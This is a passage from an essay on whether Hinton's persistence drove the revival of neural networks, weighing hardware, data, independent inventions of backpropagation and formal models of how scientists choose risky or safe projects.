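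At 11% a year the total doubles in less than seven years, so a topic can lose half its share in that time even if its number of papers stays the same. The second decline may have been mostly of this kind. The smooth curve needs some caution because Ish and colleagues took their keywords from software documentation and conference programmes of 2018 and 2019. They included "logistic regression," a standard method in medicine and social science, so they partly measured the growth of statistics.

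Newer counts add little information about the lean years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences but starts in 2000. Pernici and Stancu (2025) focused on the overall trend in AI publications and on the two largest countries.

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The collapse was mainly in symbolic AI. Two general conferences had dominated in the 1980s, and expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, had drawn companies and investors to them. The San Diego neural network conference of 1987 met just as the decline began. By the late 1990s neural networks were out of favour too, so a student looking for a rising field had little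 reason to choose either them or symbolic AI.

Cardon and colleagues also interviewed a French vision researcher who recalled that until 2010 nobody could publish a paper on neural networks, and that when LeCun visited the laboratory nobody wanted to eat with him. The claim about publishing is plainly untrue of academic publishing in general, but it may be true of the conferences that mattered to a vision researcher. A count of all papers cannot show such a loss of standing.

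### Work under other names

None of the papers in the table of 1970s researchers has any of Cardon and colleagues' connectionist search terms in its title. Anderson used the phrase "neural network," but the search required "artificial neural network" or one of several more specialised terms. The database has no abstracts for most papers that old, so a search can usually match only their titles. These papers therefore affect the curve only when a later paper cites them.

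Researchers used other labels from the beginning. Minsky and Papert noticed that some early groups worked under the names "adaptive" or "self-organizing" networks or automatic control. After the first decline, Widrow's adaptive filters belonged to signal processing, and engineering schools did much other work on learning from examples as pattern recognition. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the history of the name, Haigh argued that whether people called a project AI depended more on its institution and funder than on its technical content. IBM's speech recognition group of the 1970s did not regard its work as AI, though ARPA was then funding speech recognition as AI.

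The same difficulty affects neuroscience, where several of the people in the table would have found readers. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) identifies a group of papers on neural networks only from 1985 to 1989. Brain modellers had been publishing on neural networks for years, but few would have described their papers in the language of AI.

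### Papers and money

A count of papers gives the same weight to one from an engineer at a Japanese broadcaster as to one from a laboratory with its own large computer. Testing a network on real images took more equipment than working out the equations of a memory network.

Olazaran gives Fleck's figure of 75% as ARPA's share of American AI funding, but Cardon and colleagues give it as the share of ARPA and Air Force money for AI that went to the circle around MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Papert, who belonged to that circle, later retold the dispute as a fairy tale about two sisters, one for each approach. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), he wrote that for the next decade "all the rewards of the kingdom" went to the descendants of the symbolic sister, and that expert systems did best of all.

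## Whether persistence was the cause

Papert's fairy tale explains the decline of neural networks but not their recovery. The strong persistence claim is that they recovered because Hinton and a handful of others refused to quit. But computers and datasets were growing meanwhile, and several people discovered the key training method independently, so neural networks might have come back anyway. The best way to compare these explanations is to ask how much later the recovery would have happened without Hinton and the others.

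### Computers and data

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is about cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are its main example. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor moves numbers to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which this work quickly clogs. A graphics chip, designed to draw video games, does hundreds of small calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

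The design of the networks changed much less than their size. According to Understanding AI, a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as the 2012 ImageNet winner. The winner also trained on 20 times as many images as the standard digit dataset contained, so training it took about 20,000 times as much work. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, estimates that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or about 600 times cheaper over those 14 years. That leaves a factor of about 30, which graphics chips more than covered by training the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could. This arithmetic is crude because a convolutional network uses each weight many times per image and the long-run trend already includes some of the gain from graphics chips. Still, it suggests that a university laboratory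 could not have trained a network of this size until shortly before one did.

The images were not available much earlier either. Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far. She and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, with three people checking each of 14 million images. Li released the dataset in 2009. Nvidia's contribution was CUDA, a platform announced in 2006 that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Investors disliked the expense, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. Li and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were also persisting with unpopular projects, but neither had neural networks in mind.

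Sutton (2019) argues more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. If that is right, neural networks were likely to win once computing was cheap, however few people believed in them in 1995. But his own examples show that cheap computing favoured different methods at different times. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on search and used little learning. In speech recognition, statistical models were winning in the 1970s, long before neural networks did. Faster computers can explain when a method starts to work, but only if someone has already developed it.

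Hinton's later career offers a small test of Hooker's idea. In 2017 he and two colleagues published capsule networks, which were meant to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as their poor handling of rotated objects. Hooker reports that capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely badly on graphics chips. Although the same stubborn researcher backed them, they have made little headway and have not replaced convolutional networks. They may also just be a worse idea, which is hard to find out when they run so badly on graphics chips.

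Hardware explains the second decline better than the first. Yovits, Rosenblatt's early funder at the Navy, thought Rosenblatt had "lived in the wrong period" and that a large machine would have been pointless because the means to build what he wanted did not exist. Yovits was probably right about the machine, since without a way to train the middle layers, most of the extra money would have gone into bigger versions of networks with known limits.

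Papert pointed out that the small demonstrations of 1986 would have run on 1960s computers, which implies that hardware did not hold up backpropagation. Schmidhuber notes that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970, and that desktop computers had just reached the wealthier academic laboratories. A researcher could therefore have run the experiment in 1970, but would probably have had to ask for time on a shared machine for work that most colleagues thought worthless. Asked whether someone could have tried backpropagation earlier, Papert said it "wouldn't have made any difference," since the science had been around for years and nobody was paying attention.

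### How many people invented backpropagation

These are the main inventions and near misses:

| Year | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Henry Kelley, United States | A precursor in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as rockets |
| 1962 | Frank Rosenblatt, United States | The phrase "back-propagating error correction," but no general method |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa, Finland | The general method, in a master's thesis that did not mention neural networks |
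| 1974 | Paul Werbos, United States | An equivalent method, applied to political forecasting |
| 1981 | Paul Werbos | A conference paper proposing the method for neural networks |
| 1985 | David Parker, United States | A similar method for neural networks |
| 1985 | Yann LeCun, France | A similar method for neural networks |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, United States | The method, with demonstrations of what a network could learn by it |

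Accounts disagree on some of the dates for backpropagation. Hooker credits its first invention to a 1963 paper and dates Linnainmaa's to 1976, the year of a later publication of his work. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* adds that the control theorist Stuart Dreyfus had a simpler derivation, using only the chain rule, in 1962. Robert Hecht-Nielsen wrote in 1991 that probably nobody had found the earliest version yet.

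Repeated invention only counts against the persistence claim if the inventors worked independently, and Werbos doubted that they all did. He recalled a party in the Cambridge area, after he had begun his thesis, where a stranger told him that somebody was writing a thesis on "continuous feedback," which could calculate all the derivatives of a complicated system in a single pass. Werbos thought the idea had spread from him by word of mouth to the people who later became famous for it. Rumelhart denied this, and there is no documentary evidence either way. But Parker and LeCun also appear to have worked separately from Rumelhart's group, so neural networks would very likely have gained backpropagation before long even if that group had never met.

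Having the method was not enough, though. Linnainmaa's thesis had no effect on neural network research, and Werbos spent a decade failing to interest people in his version. LeCun, who had as much reason as anyone to complain, wrote in 1988 that the importance of the 1986 work should not be overlooked: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm." Rumelhart's group also had a two-volume book, a grant, and an audience of psychologists who were tired of symbolic models. If Hinton had left the field in 1980, the group would probably still have had the method, since by Hinton's own account Rumelhart invented it there.

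### Schmidhuber's objection

Beyond the quarrel over one algorithm, Schmidhuber also objects to the usual story that the field lay abandoned from 1969 until the 1980s. He calls it misleading because research on deep networks was "alive and kicking" in the 1960s and 1970s, especially outside the English-speaking world.

Schmidhuber's best example is the work of Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Soviet Ukraine, who published a learning method for networks of many layers in 1965. They added one layer at a time, set its weights by regression, and used separate data to remove the units that did not help. By 1971 they had a network with eight layers. Some of its units multiplied inputs together, which is enough to compute XOR. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all the layers together by small corrections, and his student Saito trained a five-layer network, with two layers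 of adjustable weights, to learn classes that no straight line could separate. Schmidhuber concludes that the 1969 book addressed a problem that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had solved four years earlier.

"Solved" is too strong, at least for the large networks that Rosenblatt wanted. But the Ukrainian method remained in use for decades, particularly in Eastern Europe, so there was a second tradition of deep networks that owed nothing to Hinton. This seriously weakens any version of the persistence claim in which only a few people in Britain and North America kept work on deep networks going.

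The objection also applies to the return of neural networks. In 2011 Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland used graphics chips to train a deep convolutional network, which they later called DanNet after the postdoc Dan Ciresan. It won four image contests in a row, two of them in 2011. In August 2011, over a year before the ImageNet deadline, it won a traffic-sign contest with 68% fewer errors than its nearest rival, by Schmidhuber's figures. If the Toronto team had never entered ImageNet, someone following these contests could have drawn the same lesson, though probably more slowly, because fewer vision researchers cared about traffic signs.

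Schmidhuber admits that he is writing a history in which his own team features prominently, and says it is his duty to document what he knows. His chronology is mostly sound, and his critics have mainly disputed how much weight to put on being first. Hinton replied to him in April 2020, after Schmidhuber attacked the citation for Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton agreed he had not invented the method, and said that Rumelhart had invented it without knowing of the earlier inventors in other fields. But Hinton claimed to have been the person to "clearly demonstrate that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations," which he said made the method popular.

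Hinton and Schmidhuber disagree less than their tone suggests. Schmidhuber accepts that the 1986 experiments showed this, but insists that Amari's network had learned useful internal representations about two decades earlier. He has also written that whoever popularises a method should get credit for popularising it. Most of the dispute is about credit, which doesn't determine what would have happened without Hinton. Schmidhuber's own career also doesn't support a case against persistence in general, since he worked on neural networks throughout the second decline and was one of the few believers Hinton named to Mitchell. His history shows that the field could have managed without Hinton, but it doesn't show that the field would have succeeded if nobody had kept believing in neural networks.

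### Counting the failures

All of this concerns one idea that worked. To find out whether persistence generally helps, one would need to count the ideas that didn't. Suppose there are 200 unpopular research programmes, and that 100 of them keep an advocate who refuses to quit (these numbers are invented):

| | Kept an advocate | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 100 | 100 |
| Eventually succeeded | 5 | 2 |
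| Failed | 95 | 98 |

Newcomers revived the two abandoned programmes that succeeded. Persistence raised the chance of success from 2% to 5%, but 95 of the 100 persistent advocates still failed. A historian who studies only the seven successes will miss those failures, find that five of the seven had a persistent advocate, and may well conclude that persistence is the key to success.

Even the three-point difference may overstate the effect of persistence. People are more likely to give up on bad ideas, so the programmes that kept an advocate were probably better to begin with. But the table doesn't account for time. If the two revived programmes succeeded 20 years late, advocates could have been valuable there too. And three extra successes might be well worth 100 careers if one of them matters as much as neural networks, though not for most of the 100 people.

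Douglas Lenat, who spent about four decades on Cyc, is the most useful real comparison. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* says he knew that writing down common sense could take decades, perhaps centuries, and was determined to try. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to reach about 30 million assertions. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened.

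In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for practical use. Lenat's company became financially stable and found commercial customers, but its known products used standard methods that larger firms also sold. Cyc had no results on public benchmarks, so outsiders had little to judge it by. Gary Marcus is kinder in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, arguing that every young AI researcher should know about Cyc because getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done." Marcus has long argued for symbolic methods, but he is right that a project can fail while its problem remains worth working on.

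An outsider in 1995 would have struggled to tell Lenat's bet from Hinton's. Both men had pursued their ideas for over a decade, had found money to continue, and thought most of their colleagues were wrong. Hinton's advice to keep an idea until you have worked out why it is wrong would not have stopped Lenat, who never thought he had found the reason. The difference in the record is that neural networks kept producing small results that outsiders could check, such as error rates on handwritten digits. Such results may be a better guide than conviction to which unpopular ideas deserve more time, although the same tests favoured support vector machines for years.

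Persistence did bring success in other cases. Richard Sutton and his PhD supervisor, Andrew Barto, began working around 1980 on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. It was a minor subject for many years, and they received the Turing Award for it in 2025. But Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* attributes AI's successes mostly to cheaper computing, which somewhat weakens the use of his career as proof that persistence was decisive.

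The biochemist Katalin Karikó had a harder time than Hinton did after 1982. She worked on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, and failed to win grants for using it as a medicine. The University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of RNA's building blocks stops it from provoking a damaging immune reaction, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. The Covid vaccines later provided something close to a control. Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna used modified RNA, and their vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. The German company CureVac used unmodified RNA, and its vaccine was about 48% effective. CureVac also gave a lower dose and tested against newer variants, so the modification may not explain the whole gap, but there is no comparison even this good for neural networks.

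### What had to exist when the chips arrived

The best argument for persistence is that, although hardware and data were necessary, graphics chips are no use for neural networks unless someone knows how to train the networks, and that knowledge lives largely in people and programs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) applies this idea to research on language models, advising researchers to anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available.

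Hinton's laboratory had done roughly that. In 2009 his group used CUDA to train a speech network, and he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. By the time ImageNet was available, he had students who believed in neural networks and had practice with the chips. Researchers who had stayed with neural networks also built some of the software. Hooker argues that LISP and Prolog, the standard AI languages until the mid-1990s, were clumsy for neural networks, and that a healthy set of tools appeared only in the 2000s, beginning with Lush in 2002. LeCun and Léon Bottou, who had both been working on neural networks since the 1980s, wrote Lush.

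The ImageNet contest provides the strongest evidence for this reply. It first ran in 2010, with 11 teams. CUDA had been available for over three years, and the images were free to any entrant. A support vector machine won that year, and another won in 2011 with barely any improvement on the first. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's team in 2012 was the first to enter a deep neural network. So for two years the vision researchers who entered the contest had access to the ingredients but did not combine them. Li thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact" behind glass.

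Two years is much shorter than Hinton's decades of unfashionable work, however, and some of the people who ran neural networks on graphics chips were outside his circle. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a small network on one in 2004, and a Microsoft group that included Simard ran convolutional networks in 2006. Both efforts came before ImageNet, and neither led to a boom.

### How many years persistence saved

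The answer depends on whether we imagine only Hinton missing or everyone who believed in neural networks. Without Hinton, backpropagation would probably have reached neural networks within a year or two of 1986, and the work in Switzerland suggests that deep networks would have taken over computer vision at most a year or two later than they did. Without any believers after 1995, a newcomer would have needed to find the old papers, ignore the general opinion of them, and rediscover much of the practical craft. That might have taken three years or fifteen, and where someone guesses within that range depends mostly on temperament. Hooker admits a similar limit to her own argument, since it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

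Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty by taking graphics cards from 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2010, training convolutional networks on the images available in each year, and finding the earliest date at which the networks beat the support vector machines of the time. If that date is 2006, the believers were slow, and the hardware explanation is weaker. If it is 2010 or 2011, they were about as quick as anyone could have been, and researchers would only have to estimate how long outsiders would have taken to try.

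The best evidence about that delay would be a list of everybody who ran a neural network on a graphics chip before 2012 and who had taught them. If many of them had no link to the believers, that would suggest a short delay. The teams that entered ImageNet in 2010 and 2011 could also say whether they had considered neural networks and why they decided against them, though any emails or grant applications from the time would be better evidence than their memories. The hardest thing to collect is the right-hand column of the invented table, a fair sample of abandoned ideas from many sciences, with the dates when new tools made each one practical and when, if ever, somebody noticed.

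## Models of why researchers choose safe projects

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought researchers needed conventional work, whereas the pressure claim implies that they would mostly avoid it if grants and careers let them. He gave his 1959 lecture "The Essential Tension" at a conference on identifying creative scientists, where open-mindedness was much admired. He argued that researchers have to know a tradition thoroughly before they can usefully break with it, because only someone who knows what an experiment should show will notice when it shows something else. He thought a good scientist had to be both a traditionalist and a rebel. In a later essay, he divided these roles among scientists, arguing that reasonable people weigh the same evidence differently, so some take up a new theory early while others hold out, and the field avoids committing entirely to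 one side.

Other philosophers have since built mathematical models of the group version. Such models can show which rewards would lead a sensible person to choose safe projects, but not whether researchers actually do. Some of the results count against the claim that researchers are under pressure to choose such projects.

### How competition for credit spreads people out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray photographs are more likely to give the answer than guesswork with toy models, so the chemists, all rational, use X-rays, and "they are still working on the problem." Each judged the odds correctly, but the hundredth chemist to take up X-rays adds almost nothing and might have found the answer by building models.

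Suppose that n people using method A succeed with probability 0.8n/(n + 10), and n people using method B succeed with probability 0.3n/(n + 10). The first few people make a large difference and later ones make less and less. If one method's success has no bearing on the other's, 100 people can divide themselves like this:

| People on A | People on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
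|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 78 | 22 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Moving 22 people from method A to method B lowers A's chance of success by about two percentage points and gives B a one-in-five chance. A wise director of research would move them, even though A is a much better method.

Kitcher then removed the director and made the chemists selfish. They now want a prize, and everyone who worked on a successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Suppose each success earns one unit of credit, shared among its workers. With all 100 on A, each expects 0.73/100, or about 0.007. The first person to switch to B expects 0.3/11, or about 0.027, nearly four times as much. People keep switching until the two shares are about equal, with 77 on A and 23 on B, and the chance that somebody succeeds is again 0.77.

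The selfish chemists do as well as the wise director, but partly by luck. If B's chance of success could never exceed 0.1, the best division would put nine people on it, but only three would choose it if they were seeking credit.

Scientists don't usually share credit so evenly. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit, and a rival who was a week behind gets none. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) defends the rule, which seems harsh and wasteful of the runners-up's work, as a way of allocating people among research programmes. A second discovery of the same thing adds little benefit for society, so society has little reason to reward it. If, in the example, only the first success earns credit and a coin toss decides which method was first when both succeed, credit-seekers settle at 85 on A and 15 on B, and the chance of success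 is still 0.77. Method A gains people because B's workers now lose half their credit, on average, whenever A also succeeds, which is most of the time.

If Kitcher's model is roughly right, competition for credit sends people toward neglected work. Someone choosing a topic in 2000 would have found support vector machines crowded and neural networks nearly empty, and the few people who stayed with neural networks later shared a great deal of credit. Kitcher also argues that a field can benefit from stubborn researchers. His example is Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks du Toit may have been unreasonable, but that geology was still better off for having him.

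### What the credit-seekers would have to know

Kitcher himself found one exception, methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. Suppose each method needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success, still 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. In one of Kitcher's formulas, the chance of success is the full chance times 3s² − 2s³, where s is the fraction of those 20 people in place. With everyone on A, each person has a 0.8% chance of the prize. Someone who leaves alone for B has a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves. If five people leave together, each has a 0.9% chance. Kitcher concluded that science benefits from "a certain amount of local autocracy," because a laboratory director who changes direction takes the graduate students along. Hinton's workshops and summer schools may have similarly helped people move together who would not have moved alone.

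The chemists also know the odds of each method and how many people are working on it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, and limited how many colleagues each could see. Scientists who could see everyone divided themselves well, with more than half on the harder project. When they could see fewer colleagues, more of them chose the easier one, and below a certain point nobody worked on the harder project. They couldn't see how crowded the easier project was, so they overestimated how much they would add to it.

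Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were. This misplaced between 1% and 12% of the scientists, again mostly onto the easier project, although with only 50 scientists too many chose the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that real scientists would agree. A method rests on assumptions that are either right or wrong, so its true chance of success is arguably 1 or 0, and any number in between is an opinion. Opinions about neural networks differed enough in 1995 for Vapnik and Jackel to bet dinners on them. Disagreement helped when the scientists could see very few colleagues, because some of them thought the harder project was easier than it was and stayed with it.

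*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) disputes the idea that credit reliably goes to whoever was first. News of a discovery spreads from person to person, and people credit whoever they hear about. In the paper's simulations, two scientists make the same discovery at once, and the prestige goes to the one credited by two-thirds of the community. Well-connected scientists win more often. When members of an established group competed with equally able newcomers, they won 42% of the contests, lost 17%, and tied the rest. When scientists also chose projects based on where people like them got credit, the community quickly moved away from the best division of scientists among projects.

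Backpropagation fits this objection well. Linnainmaa and Werbos had the method years before 1986, but the credit went mostly to a group with better connections and a better demonstration. A student who expected to be treated like Werbos would have little reason to work on a neglected method. But Rubin and Schneider point out that an unknown scientist might also prefer a less promising field because it has no famous rival to take the credit. Their argument weakens Strevens's conclusion without clearly supporting the claim that researchers are pressured to choose safe projects.

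Strevens has since examined how the priority rule can fail. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several causes of herding, in which one programme attracts far more people than it can use. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science* reports simulations in which scientists racing to be first gradually adopt smaller samples, so their results become less reliable. This is a pressure toward hasty work rather than conventional work.

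### When the job depends on a review

All these credit-seekers care only about their average credit. A postdoc with two years of salary left can't live on an average. Suppose that a researcher has time for three projects before a review. A safe project pays 1 unit of credit with probability 0.9, and a risky project pays 20 units with probability 0.1. The researcher keeps the job by reaching a minimum total, or bar, which is either 2 or 4:

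| Plan | Average credit | Chance of keeping the job, bar of 2 | Chance of keeping the job, bar of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safe | 2.7 | 97% | 0% |
| Two safe, one risky | 3.8 | 83% | 10% |
| One safe, two risky | 4.9 | 19% | 19% |
| Three risky | 6.0 | 27% | 27% |

With a bar of 2, the safe plan is far better for the researcher, though three risky projects would earn more than twice as much credit on average. This is the simplest form of the claim that researchers are pressured to choose safe projects, and it doesn't require anyone to be timid or prejudiced. The committee wants evidence of steady work and the researcher wants a salary, so the "prudent professors" whom O'Brien contrasted with Rosenblatt are behaving sensibly, even though science loses more than half the credit it might have had.

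With a bar of 4, the pressure reverses. Three safe projects can never earn more than 3, so the researcher has to gamble. A committee that hires only the best of many applicants has much the same effect. Suppose eleven people compete for one post, and ten of them choose three safe projects. If the eleventh does the same, each has about a 9% chance. Choosing three risky projects instead raises the eleventh's chance to 27%, because one success is enough to beat the other ten. So whether fierce competition favours safe work depends on whether committees reward a solid record or a spectacular one.

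The order of the projects matters too. With a bar of 2, a researcher can do two safe projects first. If both succeed, which happens 81% of the time, the third can be risky without endangering the job. The overall chance of keeping the job is still 97%. A tenured professor is in the same position for the rest of their career, which fits the finding in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) that longer grants increase willingness to take risks more among tenured professors than among untenured ones.

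The example's result depends on its numbers. If a risky project succeeded half the time, a researcher who tried three would keep the job 88% of the time under either bar, and the safe plan would lose most of its advantage at the lower one. The example also leaves out that researchers can divide their time, publish something modest from a failed project, or move to another university, and that they care about more than keeping a job. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) concludes that scientists pass up most chances for risky, high-impact work, but still take more risk than they would if they wanted only citations.

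### Judging plans and judging results

Funders review proposals before the work is done (ex ante review), while journals review finished work (ex post review). In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) argued that these two kinds of review push scientists toward different questions.

A small calculation gives the main idea. Suppose that people value an experiment by how far its result moves the field's opinion. The field gives claim X a 10% chance of being true. An experiment that confirmed X would move opinion by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1, and one that refuted it would move opinion by only 0.1. The field gives claim Y a 50% chance, so a test of Y moves opinion by 0.5 either way. A panel that shares the field's opinions will value the two experiments like this:

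- Claim X: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
- Claim Y: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The panel funds the test of Y. A researcher who privately thinks that X has a 60% chance of being true would value the test of X at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is more than the test of Y. If a journal is the only judge, the researcher can test X and be judged on the result, but a panel that has to approve the plan gives no weight to the researcher's private belief.

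The panel in this example accepts uncertainty, since nobody knows how the test of Y will turn out, but it rejects X because the field thinks X is probably false. So the model explains pressure toward conventional questions better than pressure toward safe ones. Hinton was in a similar position in the 1990s. He thought neural networks had a good chance of succeeding and most reviewers didn't, but small experiments on a modest computer needed no advance approval.

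One weakness is that real panels consider the applicant's record as well as the plan, and may take a strong researcher's conviction as evidence. The field is also often right. If most claims that the field gives a 10% chance of being true are false, a panel that refuses to test them saves money, and a lone researcher who gives one a 60% chance is usually mistaken. Someone also has to pay for the experiment before a journal can judge it. In slides on the paper, Gross gave funders the more modest advice that their criteria are often subtly ambiguous and that clarifying them would help applicants.

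Gross and Bergstrom explained in 2024 why rewarding results, which the 2021 argument might suggest funders should do, also causes trouble. Announcing their paper "Rationalizing risk aversion in science," Bergstrom noted that researchers blame granting agencies for not funding risky work, while funders say that researchers don't propose it. The earlier paper supported the researchers' complaint, and the new one supported the funders'. The new paper's abstract, quoted in Research on Research Institute's *Can scientific productivity be optimized*, describes an economic model of contracts in which nobody can observe a scientist's effort or how risky a project was.

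Suppose that a researcher values the time and effort of doing a project properly at $9,000, that a neglected project always fails, and that the employer sees only whether the project succeeded. A safe project succeeds 90% of the time, so a $10,000 bonus for success is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. A risky project succeeds 10% of the time, so the bonus has to be $90,000, and nine times out of ten a hard-working researcher gets nothing. The average reward is the same, but most people who depend on the income would take the safe project. Paying for failures as well would protect researchers who take risks, but it would weaken the incentive to work, because an idle researcher could collect the money and blame bad luck.

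This model neatly explains why both sides can be sincere without assuming a bias against new ideas, but it does assume that scientists would slack off on a fixed salary. Many people who go into research would not, and for them the conflict largely disappears. Colleagues can also often see effort in code, data and laboratory notebooks, so a university that looked at those could forgive a failure without rewarding idleness. The model is probably most accurate for large funders, who see little of the work they pay for.

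A related result in economics is that rewards for measurable performance draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) applies this result to science. Exploratory work suffers because its importance may be unclear until later, and AI tools may make the problem worse by letting researchers adapt to the rewards faster.

### Whether professional science breeds caution

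In a 2015 article, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that science became more conservative as it turned into a profession and then came to depend on peer-reviewed grants and large projects. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, so a system that discourages radical alternatives is likely to miss important ones. According to *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019), Stanford's causes include funding bodies, peer review at journals, the rising age at which researchers get their own laboratories, and severe competition for posts.

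Stanford's argument is plausible, but it rests on what institutions would be expected to do, and he doesn't measure how cautious scientists were before and after each change. The amateurs of earlier centuries were a small group, and they were free to pursue strange ideas partly because they had private incomes. O'Connor also found that one of Stanford's causes may have the opposite effect.

O'Connor's model has 100 laboratories that make no decisions. Half are conservative and half are risk-taking. By "conservative" she means dependable, so her model is about safe projects. In each round, every laboratory tries a project. Then the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes, and a student of the laboratory with the most credit in another random sample opens a new one. Conservative laboratories succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit. Risk-taking laboratories earn more when they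 succeed, but each has its own randomly drawn success rate. In one version, nearly a third of them can never succeed, and the best succeed 18% of the time. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each for every setting.

When a risky success was worth 10 units, risk-taking laboratories averaged about 0.5 per round and conservative ones 0.8, yet risk-taking took over the community as often as conservatism did. This happened because the laboratories at the very top supplied most of the next generation, and the best risk-takers earned about 1.8 per round, more than twice what any conservative laboratory could expect. Larger samples, which let only the very best laboratories place a student, helped the risk-takers further. O'Connor concluded that Stanford may have been too quick to link competition with caution, though each young scientist could still be choosing cautiously.

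In her model, risk-taking spreads when the students of successful risk-takers inherit their teachers' success rate. If the students succeed no more often than other risk-takers, their laboratories soon decline and conservative ones spread. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build more such models, but a student of Einstein can't be expected to repeat what Einstein did. Neural network research seems to have been unusually easy to pass on to students. Hinton's students left with practical skills that they could apply to speech, images or text.

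O'Connor presents her model as an explanation of how conservatism could possibly arise. She says it leaves out the fact that young researchers often have to publish on their own quickly to get a job. Adding this requirement, which is the bar of 2 in the earlier example, might reverse her result about competition. In her model, conservative laboratories also never train risk-takers, or the reverse, although Longuet-Higgins trained Hinton. She cites Adrian Currie's point that laboratory heads may avoid risky projects to protect their students. Kummerfeld and Zollman have argued that scientists would rather let somebody else do the risky experiment and then use the result.

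### Keeping an idea alive long enough

In the models so far, all researchers at least know which projects are available. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead models scientists exploring a map they can't see. Each of the map's 10,201 squares represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents how important the resulting discovery would be. The map is flat except for two hills. Followers move to the best neighbouring square that has already been explored, while mavericks avoid explored squares. Ten scientists who ignored one another found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, though sometimes very slowly. Even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs, because most of them ended up circling among squares that other followers had explored. Mavericks did far better than either group, and a few mavericks also made followers more productive.

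This result strongly supports the view that science needs rebels, but the model leaves out the pressures that are said to push researchers toward safe projects. In the model, research costs nothing, every visit to a square yields a true finding, and nobody loses a job for spending years on the plain. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, looked at scientists who are reluctant to take risks and found that paying them to do so had a small but significant effect. Pesonen objects more generally that models of scientific inquiry rarely connect with actual data.

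Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, studied how long a scientific community should keep disagreeing. In his simulations, scientists choose between two treatments, try the one they think is better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. Communities in which everybody talked to everybody agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often. One of his examples is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

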